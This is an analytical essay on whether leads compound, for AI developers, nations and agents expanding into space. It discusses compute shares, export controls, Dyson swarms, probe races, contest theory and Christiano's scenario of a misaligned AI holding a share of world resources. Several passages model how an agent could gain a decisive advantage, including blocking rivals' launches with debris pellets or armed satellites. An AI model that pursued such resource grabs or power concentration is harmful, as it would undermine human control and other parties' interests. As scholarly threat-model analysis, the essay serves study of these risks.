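Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the usual rate of 14 points a year, so the lag depends somewhat on how one measures it. In cyber-security, where a lead has more obvious military uses, open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

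The American lead over China has lasted much longer than any company's. Epoch AI found that since 2023, every model to top the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap has varied between four and 14 months. It has not yet become the runaway lead that Davidson described.

As with Davidson's two economies, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. If the best models improve by 14 points a year, a follower seven months behind is about 8 points short. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, a seven-month lag would leave it about 16 points short.

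### Whether the feedback is getting stronger

The strongest reason to expect longer leads is that AI systems may take over more of the work of improving AI. Coding agents already write and test software with little supervision. Epoch estimates that their use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about once a month. If these agents make researchers much more productive, a company with better models and spare compute could improve its AI faster than its rivals.

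Spending on agents measures how much researchers use them, not how much faster the research goes. It also cannot keep doubling every month for long, since that would multiply it about 4,000 times in a year. If AI had already sped up AI research a great deal, the best scores on the Capabilities Index would probably be rising faster and faster. Instead, they have risen along a roughly straight line since September 2024, which gives no sign that the loop has begun to run away. The index could still miss an acceleration, because nobody knows whether a point near the top represents the same improvement as a point lower down.

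Better software is also making each chip more useful. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. A company that kept such improvements to itself would gain on its rivals, but much of the benefit reaches everyone who buys its products. In August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged help from AI, up from 4 percent in April. Developers that sell their best models give similar help to outside researchers, including those who work for rivals. The feedback would favour the leader more if it kept its best models for internal use.

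OpenAI and Anthropic could also keep gaining share of compute by renting chips that others now use. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, they reach 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow hardly any faster than the industry can make chips.

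They may reach that point sooner. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If growth in the world total settled at the same rate and the two companies still quadrupled their computing power each year, their combined share would rise from 20 to 80 percent in about three years. They would then compete directly with each other for new chips, and neither could grow much faster than the total without taking share from the other.

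### Export controls as a way to hold down a rival

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia loses revenue and China gets less compute, so the United States gives up an absolute gain for a relative one without attacking anything. Davidson thought that a country trying to outgrow the world would have to do this on a larger scale. American officials have justified the controls mainly by the military uses of AI, which fits Powell's account of why states care about relative gains. The policy is therefore poor evidence that a state safe from attack would do the same.

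Chinese companies' small and falling share of the world's chips suggests that the export controls have had some effect. But American companies were also spending heavily in the same years, which would have reduced China's share even without the controls. The controls have also encouraged a substitute for American chips. After official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip paused, Huawei became China's largest source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated performance. By April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export a more advanced chip, the H200.

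Some chips reach China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the difference is consistent with over $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips. An earlier estimate put smuggling at more than 100,000 chips in 2024. Chinese companies legally owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so even several years of smuggling at that rate would still leave them far behind.

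Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI explains that current American rules generally allow this, with some restrictions on users and purposes. The 5 percent figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so Chinese developers must use more compute than it indicates.

The five largest American owners of AI chips have about 14 times as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, but the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind. One explanation is that methods spread much more easily than hardware. Another is that a developer needs only enough chips to train one very good model, and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. The hardware gap could matter more if AI systems come to do most AI research, because a country's research effort would then depend on how many of them it could run at once. Export controls on chips could therefore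 do more to hold back China's models later, even if they have done little so far.

### What it would cost to slow down

Pausing alone is risky for a company because the gaps between companies are small. Astra led Fable 5.1 by about seven weeks of progress, so if OpenAI had stopped improving its models for two months, Anthropic would probably have passed it. If both had stopped for the same two months, neither would have gained on the other, but Google would have gained on both. If every American developer stopped for seven months and Chinese developers kept their pace, the average American lead would be gone. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat, though, because they would have fewer new methods to copy.

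Existing contracts make a joint pause harder. During a pause, Anthropic would still owe most of the $71 billion due within a year, and OpenAI would have to persuade investors to cover its losses while its products weren't improving. A company with large cash reserves and an older business, such as Google, could wait more easily. Rivals could therefore disagree about how long a pause should last even if all of them wanted one.

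In October 2026, investors sold shares in the largest companies over the cost of AI, giving those companies a reason to slow down. Microsoft, which had kept its spending in check, saw the smallest fall. Yet Amazon and Google kept their spending plans for the year, and Meta raised the lower end of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Either fear of falling behind or confidence that the investment will pay off would explain this. A company driven only by confidence might slow down if its customers lost interest, but one that feared its rivals would also want to see them slow down.

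## First-mover advantages in the solar system and beyond

AI companies that fall behind today can catch up partly because they can always buy more chips. A rival in space might not be able to catch up if the leader had already claimed all the resources within reach. Nobody has the industry in space to do this yet, so the arguments rest on physics and simple models. The main disagreement is about whether rivals would let anyone get far enough ahead to claim those resources.

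### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two agents each send a factory into space that can build copies of itself from local material. Each agent's industry doubles in a fixed time T, but one agent starts earlier by a time d. While both keep growing, the early starter is larger by a constant factor:

relative size = 2^(d/T)

A one-year head start gives an AI system twice as much industry as a rival growing at the same rate if industry doubles every year, and 4,096 times as much if it doubles every month. In an economy growing at 3 percent a year, the leader would have only 3 percent more.

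The same formula gives the number of factories a late rival needs to catch up. If industry doubles every month, a rival that starts a year late can draw level immediately by sending 4,096 factories instead of one. Sending 1,000 makes up about ten months. Wealth therefore protects a large agent against a small one that moves first, but not for long, because each further month of delay doubles the number of factories needed.

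A late starter with better technology can also catch up. Suppose the first mover doubles every 12 months and a rival, starting a year later, doubles every 11. The rival catches up 11 years after it starts, provided unclaimed resources still remain.

### How a finite resource makes a lead permanent

If everything within reach has an owner after eight years, the rival in that example never catches up. By then the first mover's share has fallen from 67 percent to 55 percent, and it stays there as long as holdings are secure. The rival's better technology no longer helps it gain territory because none is left unclaimed.

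Davidson suggested in an essay for Forethought that a leading country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources. If the United States claimed 90 percent of them while it produced 90 percent of world output, its share of output would stay at 90 percent even after other countries had copied its technology.

In this example, space preserves a lead that the country gained on Earth. Davidson is less sure that space could create one. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was at stake. It might persuade them not to resist by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty. He leaves open whether the race would be winner-takes-all.

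The head-start formula shows one way an early start could widen a lead. Suppose two blocs have 60 and 40 percent of output and grow at the same rate. If industry doubles every four months and the larger bloc starts a year earlier, the ratio of its output to the smaller bloc's rises eightfold, from 1.5 to 12, giving it 92 percent of the total.

If the smaller bloc waited for signs of scarcity before acting, it would almost certainly wait too long. When claims double at regular intervals, 99.9 percent of the resource is still free ten doublings before it runs out, and half is still free one doubling before.

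### Building a Dyson swarm

Some writers on space governance divide the competition into three stages: control of Earth, control of the Sun's energy and control of the galaxy. They think the second stage could decide the outcome if nobody wins the first. The prize would be a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. *Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* puts the world's power consumption in 2019 at 18.35 terawatts. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light and turned a third of it into useful power would supply almost seven billion times that consumption. The swarm would need to double only ten more times to catch all of the Sun's light.

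In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how quickly a fully automated industry could turn Mercury into a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The industry would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the energy would launch material into space, and most of the rest would be used to process it. Five years after launch, half of that material would be working as collectors, beaming energy back to Mercury to power more mining. Under these assumptions, the industry would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

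Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback works, because exponential growth makes up for a slow start. They consider what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, which gives little indication of when anyone will build it. The other, far more cautious estimate is that a swarm based around Mars would match the world's 2019 power consumption, less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, within fifty years.

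Suppose collectors multiply 80-fold in four years, doubling about every seven and a half months, as they roughly do in the later years of Armstrong and Sandberg's model. A first mover that is a year and a half ahead has about five times its rival's power when the swarm is nearly complete. If the first mover spent $500 million on its first collectors, a rival starting four years later would need to spend $40 billion to match it.

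That is less than a fifth of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026, so a rich rival could pay to catch up after four years if it could build and launch the equipment quickly enough. After eight years, catching up would cost $3.2 trillion. Rivals would have to notice the project in its first few years, when it would be hardest to distinguish from ordinary asteroid mining.

Arriving first may not secure access to sunlight. A rival can place its collectors closer to the Sun, where they shade the ones further out. At half the distance, it needs only a quarter of the area to catch the same light. Heat limits how close the collectors can be, since at half the distance sunlight is four times as intense and a collector's absolute temperature is about 41 percent higher. A latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could therefore take an earlier swarm's energy while leaving its hardware intact.

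### Whether rivals would wait

The strongest reason to doubt a large head start is that rivals able to build a swarm would not wait years to expand. An agent with self-copying factories in space could probably build them on Earth too, and so could any rival with the same technology. Each would expand as fast as possible. If industry doubled every month, pausing for a year would mean giving up as much growth as a modern country achieves in more than two centuries.

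Supporters of the first-mover argument reply that rivals may be growing in the wrong place. An agent that is losing on Earth could devote all its resources to expanding in space while the leaders are still competing over factories and markets at home. Its initial investment could be small, and collectors a few millimetres thick would be hard to see from Earth.

Secrecy seems difficult to combine with speed, though. Most of the necessary technology does not exist, and developing it quickly might take an effort larger than the Apollo programme. An agent could hide the early growth of its industry much more easily than the work needed to make it possible.

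The competition could also end before anyone goes to space. The sunlight reaching Earth carries more than 9,000 times as much power as people used in 2019, so energy use could double about 13 times, although waste heat would become a serious problem well before the last doubling. An agent that outgrew all the others during that growth would enter space with most of the world's industry. A head start in space matters most if several similarly strong agents are still competing by then, and such agents are also the most likely to be watching each other.

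### Blocking others from launching

A first mover could try to lengthen its head start by blocking everyone else's access to space, without destroying its rivals or seizing anything they own. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines whether someone could do this by filling low orbits with debris.

A rocket leaving Earth crosses the most crowded orbits in about eight minutes, and currently has about a one in two million chance of a mission-ending collision. In Kessler syndrome, fragments from each collision cause further collisions, so debris keeps multiplying. Even under quite pessimistic assumptions, Forethought estimates that launches after this began would average 0.25 mission-ending collisions each. About 78 percent of rockets would get through, so each successful launch would cost 28 percent more. Satellites would face a much higher risk because they stay in these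 orbits for years.

Someone who wanted to block launches could release pellets about a millimetre across, which are too small to track but large enough to wreck a rocket. If a rocket hits n pellets on average, its chance of getting through is e^(−n), so the number of launches rivals need rises exponentially with n. For an even chance that at least one rocket gets through, they need fewer than 1,000 launches when n is 7, about 15,000 when n is 10, and more than two million when n is 15.

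The estimate in Forethought's essay that 6,000 tons of debris would cause 10 hits per launch seems to rest on a mistake in converting kilograms to tons. The essay's formula gives about 59,000 tonnes, which is roughly 30 times the payload launched worldwide in 2024. Launching that much would take nearly 400 flights of SpaceX's Starship, instead of the 40 that the essay suggests, and would cost about $59 billion at $1,000 per kilogram. Launch prices may fall a long way, so the cost might not stop a determined state in 2040, but several hundred launches would be much harder than 40 to complete before anyone reacts.

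Even the corrected figure holds only if every pellet has the ideal size and every hit is fatal. Forethought thinks the real amount could be 10 to 1,000 times larger. Rockets could also carry shields, which they hardly need today. A thin outer sheet makes a fast pellet shatter or vaporise, and a second wall behind it absorbs the spray. The International Space Station has used shields of this kind for years. Small debris also falls back to Earth, so anyone blocking the orbits would have to keep replacing it.

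The plan is also strategically weak because launch sites are easy to find and attack, and rivals could send up their own craft before debris closed the orbits. An agent strong enough to hold off everyone else during hundreds of launches might already be able to dominate Earth, and would have little need for debris. Launching pellets from the Moon would be safer for the attacker, but the pellets would have to slow down to stay in low orbit. Braking in the upper atmosphere would take three to six months, and Forethought expects most loose material to be lost.

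In the forum discussion *Could space debris block access to outer space*, the researcher who had analyzed the question wrote that debris mattered much less than he first thought, but that there might be better ways to block launches. One commenter proposed a grid of satellites armed with lasers and interceptors. Rockets are fragile and easy to hit while they climb, and the satellites would get more sunlight than power stations on the ground. But the grid would have to cover the whole planet, while the other side could launch its entire fleet through one place. Nobody in the discussion worked out which side would win, so a blockade by armed satellites remains a more serious concern than debris.

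### What space law allows

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation", so no state can own the Moon, an asteroid or an orbit. The treaty is much less clear about material that somebody removes. A 2015 American law lets companies own and sell what they mine, and the Artemis Accords, a set of principles promoted by the United States, treat mining as compatible with the treaty. Critics argue that mining is a form of appropriation.

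Practice so far favours letting miners keep what they extract, though the amounts have been very small. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx together brought back less than 200 grams of asteroid material, and hardly anyone objected when the space agencies kept it. A company that took a whole asteroid would test the same principle at a scale that the people who framed it may not have had in mind.

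The United States interprets the Outer Space Treaty to mean that nobody can reserve an asteroid by claiming it, but whoever mines the metal owns it, which rewards the fastest miner. This interpretation also leaves sunlight almost unregulated, because a solar collector takes nothing from a celestial body. Solar-powered probes already operate close to the Sun without legal trouble, and the treaty doesn't limit how many collectors one owner can put there. A first mover could therefore gain control of most of the Sun's energy without clearly breaking the law.

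The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, so it depends on states being able to control those companies. If AI agents acted independently of any state, the treaty would give nobody a practical way to make them comply. The agents would need their own agreement, which would probably be easier to reach before one of them was far ahead.

### Computing in orbit in 2026

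Computing is the industry most likely to move into space soon. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) describes a Chinese constellation of 12 satellites that has run a language model in orbit, and Google's plan to put its AI chips on satellites. SpaceX applied to American regulators in January 2026 (Bain & Company, *Orbital data centers beyond the grid*) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

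In a suitable orbit, a solar panel produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night, but launching it currently costs about $1,500 per kilogram. Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of computing in orbit would cost $48 billion over five years if launch cost $250 per kilogram, compared with about $38 billion for a data centre connected to the grid. The estimate for orbit falls to $35 billion if launch cost $100 per kilogram and the equipment were somewhat lighter.

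Launch costs can fall that far only if SpaceX can reuse each Starship about ten times. By early 2026, Starship had flown 11 times, but SpaceX had not yet reused the upper stage, which has to survive re-entry from orbit. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ordinary ones and thinks they are unlikely to become competitive. A commenter in the forum discussion *Will we really put data centers in space* argued that Forethought had underestimated how complicated the satellites would be.

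Forethought does not expect a meaningful share of computing to be in orbit before 2030, but thinks much of the new capacity built in the 2030s could go there. In its slower scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2031, while forecasters expect companies to build around 100 gigawatts on the ground by 2030. Bain & Company thinks orbital data centres could begin to scale in the early 2030s.

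Even a large lead in orbital computing would not grow as the head-start formula describes, because these satellites cannot build more satellites. Forethought assumes that they lose 9 percent of their computing power a year to failures that nobody can repair. At that rate, 62 percent is left after five years, so a company that stopped launching replacements from Earth would lose its position fairly quickly.

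Whoever controls the rockets may have the more lasting advantage. Forethought considers Starship the only vehicle on course to make orbital computing cheap, with competitors three to five years behind. SpaceX also owns an AI developer, so it could launch its own chips first and charge rival developers more. Its willingness to rent Anthropic an entire data centre on the ground suggests that it might prefer income from rivals to an advantage over them, but rivals that depend on its rockets would still not have open access to orbit.

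### Why the richer side arrives first

Between the stars, an early start matters less than speed. Sandberg derives how much speed resources can buy for a civilisation that can convert matter completely into energy. Suppose a group has resources with a total mass R. It makes a fraction f into probes and converts the rest into energy, which gives it (1 − f)Rc², where c is the speed of light. The energy needed to accelerate the probes depends on their Lorentz factor, γ, which is the ratio of a moving object's total energy to its energy at rest. Probes with a total mass of fR need (γ − 1)fRc². If the group spends all its energy on acceleration, the two amounts are equal:

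(γ − 1)f = 1 − f, so γ = 1/f

An object with Lorentz factor γ travels at c√(1 − 1/γ²), so the speed of the probes is

v = c√(1 − f²)

A group that turns half of its resources into probes can send them at 87 percent of the speed of light. If two groups build probes with the same total mass, the richer one uses a smaller fraction of its resources and has more energy left for each probe. The table shows what groups with different resources achieve when each builds probes with a total mass of 0.5.

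| Resources | Fraction made into probes | Speed | Time to travel 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.866c | 1,155 years |
| 1.1 | 45% | 0.891c | 1,123 years |
| 2.0 | 25% | 0.968c | 1,033 years |
| 10.0 | 5% | 0.999c | 1,001 years |

A group with 10 percent more resources than its rival arrives about 32 years earlier. Since Sandberg assumes that claims are secure, this small initial advantage is enough for the group to get every destination that both have chosen.

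Extra resources help less and less as speeds approach the speed of light. On a journey of 1,000 light-years, a group with ten times its rival's resources arrives 154 years earlier, and even unlimited resources would not save much more time. A poorer group with a 160-year head start would therefore arrive first. Over a million light-years, it would need a head start of more than 150,000 years.

### How a poorer side could still win

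The poorer group can give up some destinations and use the saved energy to reach the rest faster. Suppose it has resources of 1.0 and cuts its probe mass from 0.5 to 0.4, which means abandoning a fifth of its targets. Its probes then travel at 0.917c, faster than the richer group's 0.891c. If the richer group finds out in time, it can make the same cut and reach 0.932c, but it too must leave a fifth of its targets for later. The poorer group therefore benefits from secrecy, and both groups have reason to choose some of their targets at random.

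Launching faster probes helps only if they survive the journey. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that at 99 percent of the speed of light, a dust grain with a mass of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. They would send 40 probes to each distant galaxy at that speed so that one would be expected to arrive, but only two at 80 percent of the speed of light. Gas between the stars also heats a fast probe. In Sandberg's calculation, a one-metre cube reaches the melting point of iron at a Lorentz factor of about 12, whereas a long probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre could withstand a factor of 96. Once both sides reach such a limit, the side with more resources can launch more probes but not faster ones, so it has more chances to win, though the other side could still win by luck.

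Braking may limit speed even sooner, because a probe must carry the fuel it needs to stop when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. The table gives the mass at launch, including fuel for braking.

| Speed | Antimatter rocket | Fusion rocket | Fission rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 0.08 kg | 20 kg | 31,100 kg |
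| 80% of light speed | 0.2 kg | 13,600 kg | 32 billion kg |
| 99% of light speed | 3.2 kg | 1.3 trillion kg | more than Jupiter |

A group with fission rockets can't realistically match a group with antimatter rockets by using more resources. Better engines matter more here than a large resource advantage, and a rival can copy an engine design much more easily than it can acquire another star's worth of energy.

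Both sides have a reason to delay launching probes, because later probes may be faster. If a probe travels a distance L at speed v₁, a faster one with speed v₂ can leave L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) later and arrive at the same time. Over a billion light-years, a speed increase of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. An agent that expects better technology soon may lose by launching now. But if everyone waits until technology stops improving, the richest agent wins, so a poorer one may prefer to launch early and hope that nobody notices.

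A slower agent can also arrive first by collecting resources on the way. Sandberg gives an example in which group 1 has 80 percent of the solar system's resources and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. Group 2 would need 361 years to go directly, but it settles nearby stars first, uses their resources to launch much faster probes, and arrives after 214 years. To arrive first, it has to gather resources for between 7 and 40 years.

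That example assumes group 2 can use new resources immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg had estimated that this takes about 40 years. With that delay, group 2 would lose the race, because the target is only 200 light-years away. Over millions of light-years, the delay would hardly matter. Sandberg also considers group 1's choice a serious mistake, because group 1 could have used its faster probes to claim the nearby stars and then launched farther. Settling nearby stars first is therefore a good strategy for every side, and it helps a poorer side mainly when a richer one does not do it.

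### Galaxies that only a fast agent can reach

Only fast probes can reach the most distant galaxies, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries those galaxies away faster than a slow probe can approach them. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched now could reach about 116 million galaxies at 50 percent of the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.1 billion at 99 percent. An agent with probes that travel at 99 percent of the speed of light could therefore reach more than three billion galaxies that a rival limited to 80 percent could never reach.

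Stopping to refuel narrows this gap. A probe launched at half the speed of light gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. If it stops every billion years to gather resources and accelerate again, it can travel 86 percent further. Probes that travel close to the speed of light gain much less from stopping.

An agent with a small share of the Sun's energy might still take part in this race. In Armstrong and Sandberg's most energy-intensive case with 30-gram machines, a complete Dyson swarm could power the launch of fusion-driven probes to all 762 million galaxies in about six hours. An agent with 1 percent of the swarm would need 25 days. If the first arrival claimed a whole galaxy, this delay would leave the smaller agent with nothing. But a 30-gram machine cannot occupy a galaxy on the day it lands. If both sides' industry doubled every seven and a half months after landing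 and neither attacked the other, a 25-day lead would give the first arrival only about 52 percent of the galaxy.

The 32-year lead in the race over 1,000 light-years would give the first arrival time for about 50 doublings, enough to leave the second with almost nothing. A small share of the swarm would also mean a long delay if the machines were heavier. If a self-copying machine has to weigh 500 tons, the upper limit that Armstrong and Sandberg consider, the same launch would take about 11,400 years with the whole swarm and more than a million years with 1 percent of it.

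## How much the race would waste and when rivals could limit it

Launching a probe faster takes extra energy that its owner could have kept. If two rivals speed up equally, both use that energy and neither gains on the other. A race for resources can therefore use up much of what the rivals are racing for, even without any attacks. How much depends on how strongly using more energy affects who wins, and on whether the rivals can agree to use less.

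### What a standard contest predicts

Economists study races like this as contests, in which agents spend resources to win a prize and can't recover what they spend. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Corchón notes in *The theory of contests* that the same formula can describe an agent's share of a prize that the rivals divide. If A spends x and B spends y on a prize worth V, A ends up with

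V × x/(x + y) − x

A should keep increasing its spending until one more unit brings in only one more unit of the prize, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. If the agents are equal, x = y and each spends V/4.

For a prize of 100 units, each rival spends 25, wins 50 and is left with 25. If both had spent only 1, each would have kept 49. But if B alone holds back and spends 1, A does best by spending 9, which wins it 90 percent of the prize. A is then left with 81 units and B with 9, which is less than the 25 B would have kept if both had spent 25.

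With n equal rivals, each spends (n − 1)V/n², so together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

The race wastes at least half of the value, even though everyone's existing holdings are safe. Each unit A spends raises A's share by lowering B's, and A has no reason to consider B's loss.

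These figures depend heavily on how decisive spending is. A more general formula raises each agent's spending to a power ε before comparing the results, and two equal rivals then spend εV/4 each. Together they waste a quarter of the prize when ε is 0.5 and all of it when ε is 2. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* explains that when ε is infinite, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the whole prize and the losers still pay. Sandberg's race, in which the richer side reaches every destination first, is close to this extreme.

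The waste also depends on the agents' goals. If each maximizes its own gain minus k times its rival's, two equal rivals spend (1 + k)V/4 each. When k is 1, as it is for equal agents that care only about their share, together they spend the whole prize and have no net gain.

The model also assumes that the spending has no other use. This is roughly true of fuel burnt in flight, but factories that an agent builds to claim asteroids can make other things afterwards. Corchón's general version allows for this by letting effort add to the value of the prize.

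Evidence from human contests is mixed. People competing for political favours often seem to spend far less than the favours are worth, a puzzle known as the "Tullock paradox" that Dickson (2022) discusses in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*. In laboratory contests, people tend to spend more than the theory predicts, perhaps because they enjoy winning or want to beat the others. Dickson also points out that most of the theory assumes a single winner, which is often unrealistic.

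Finally, the rivals can only waste resources they have. Two agents with one unit of resources each can't waste more than two units, even if they are competing for a thousand. To waste much of a galaxy, they would have to keep putting newly claimed resources into claiming more.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes settlers who spread through space by launching small craft, which he calls seeds. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star and the material around it, and builds a colony. The colony eventually spends what it has gathered on launching more seeds, many of which fail or hit dust on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first gets it.

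The number of new colonies that a colony can expect to found is

R/(C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered by launch, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose that ten of a colony's seeds would normally survive. The colony could launch earlier, with fewer resources, or aim for more distant stars, and still expect one survivor. If some colonies do this, their descendants pull ahead of the rest. Other colonies can then overtake them in the same way, until nobody can go any faster without dying out. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives on average. A colony that launches a million seeds therefore uses up the most accessible resources of a whole star system to establish one colony farther out.

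This is again selection for growth, so it can happen even if most settlers don't value speed. Those who stop to build something lasting may live very well, but they fall behind the frontier, and faster neighbours claim the empty stars ahead.

A small improvement can be worth an enormous amount of resources. If one seed in a trillion survives a journey, halving the danger per light-year raises the chance of survival to one in a million. A colony at the frontier would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each of these tougher seeds.

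Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Settlers in a hurry use the resources that support rapid growth and ignore those that take too long to yield a benefit, which might include most of a star's light and mass. He suggests that a wave of such settlers could already have passed our region, since a survey of 230 nearby stars found that matter near each star intercepted less than one percent of its light.

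Hanson acknowledges that a slower second wave could follow the first and live on the resources it left. If the second wave started from the same place and moved at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half the volume in the same time. He doesn't estimate how much of the total the first wave would burn, but the share could be small if most of the useful energy is in the kinds of resources it ignores.

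In the later and less technical *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson assumes that even moderately developed oases can defend themselves with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. The race continues anyway, because defending one oasis does not reserve the next. He gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

### Whether a patient agent could keep up

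Critics of Hanson's argument reply that an agent with other goals could copy the fast settlers at first. It would expand at nearly full speed until nothing was left to claim, and only then turn its territory into whatever it values.

Carrying those goals would barely slow a probe. A self-copying probe needs a very large store of technical knowledge, and a few extra instructions about what to do later might add a billionth to it. The rest of the probe is much heavier than its memory, so the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind a probe without them. Ordinary bad luck, such as an unusually wide gap between stars, would delay it far more.

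Selection has limited time to act on this penalty, because only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. If space were endless and full of unclaimed stars, even a penalty this small would eventually be decisive. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the patient agent would fall a trillion light-years behind, and the faster agent would have surrounded it.

Digital agents can also protect their goals against copying errors better than living things can protect their genes. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among them goes wrong only about three times in a trillion. This makes it less likely that a patient agent's probes gradually turn into settlers that care only about speed. It doesn't protect against a rival that wanted speed from the beginning or an agent that changes its mind for its own reasons.

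This reply is more convincing about who ends up with the territory than about how much of it gets burned. The patient agent would also burn resources whenever doing so let it claim more than it used up. It would stop earlier than Hanson's settlers, because it could reach no further galaxies from the last ones it settled. The saving could be large. The outer fifth of a sphere's radius contains about half its volume, so an agent that burned everything in the first four fifths of its journey and nothing after that would keep about half its territory intact.

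Hanson accepted that an agent controlling a large part of the initial frontier could end up with a large part of what remained. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use an oasis for its own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. His critics replied that building self-control into a machine is a different problem from finding a person who has it.

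Others objected that the patient agent must be able to defend its oases without using everything it has, or it will have nothing left for its other goals. Distance probably helps the defender, but the need for defence could still rule out the most patient plans. An agent might want to wait trillions of years for the universe to cool, because colder computers can do more with the same energy. If guarding its stores for that long would consume too much of them, it may have to use them early and get less computation from them.

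### When a rival has no reason to stop

The claim that a patient agent can copy its rivals is a case of the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that an AI with goals people don't share controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. He reports an argument by Jessica Taylor that people could divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so people should keep 99 percent.

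If the assumption holds, an agent's goals affect what it does with its share but not how large a share it gets. The race can still waste resources, since two agents that want to build different things could both burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one. Such a race is negative-sum, but an agreement can in principle fix it because both agents would prefer a slower one.

An agreement is much harder to reach if one side doesn't mind the waste. Some writers use the name "locusts" for agents that value only expanding and consuming as fast as possible. Burning a galaxy for a slight gain in speed is usually a terrible trade for an ordinary agent, but a locust loses nothing by it because it has no other use for the galaxy.

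The standard contest shows how this could give locusts an advantage. Suppose a locust spends 50 units on a prize of 100. The other agent does best by spending about 21, which wins it 29 percent of the prize and leaves it with fewer than 9 units after its spending. Strategy-stealing, which here means also spending 50, would preserve its equal share but leave it with nothing to use, so it works only if the agent's aim is to keep up with the locust.

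A locust that values the total amount it consumes should accept a guaranteed half of the galaxies if racing would use up stars it could have consumed later or leave it with fewer stars overall. But it has no reason to accept if it values speed for its own sake.

Estimates of how much locusts would win differ widely. Hanson's critics expect other agents to be almost exactly as competitive as locusts. Some philosophers are much less sure, because the outcome depends on unknown details of space travel and warfare. In one exchange, a participant put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 percent, and concluded that ignoring locusts would lose roughly 20 percent of the future's expected value. He reasoned that whoever reaches distant resources first can protect them using a small fraction of those resources. But he also noted that the most efficient structures may be too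 large to dodge attacks, which would make them hard to protect.

If resources are easy to defend, a locust can't take them from others, but it can still reach unclaimed resources first. Hanson also assumes easy defence, and the racers in his scenario still waste resources. The 20 percent figure therefore seems to leave out the loss from racing. That loss might be small if probes soon reach a speed limit that extra resources can't raise.

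Locusts may also never appear. The strategy-stealing assumption is very demanding if it has to hold against every imaginable set of goals, and locusts are an invented counterexample to it. But selection for growth could make ordinary agents more like locusts, by favouring any that come to value growth for its own sake.

Rivals might try to prevent this by banning locusts or by stopping one before it grew large. They would need to monitor what everyone builds and have the power to intervene. An authority able to do that could also suppress harmless experiments or use its powers for its own benefit. A locust would be easiest to stop while it was still small, but it would also be hardest to identify with certainty then.

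### How to divide the savings

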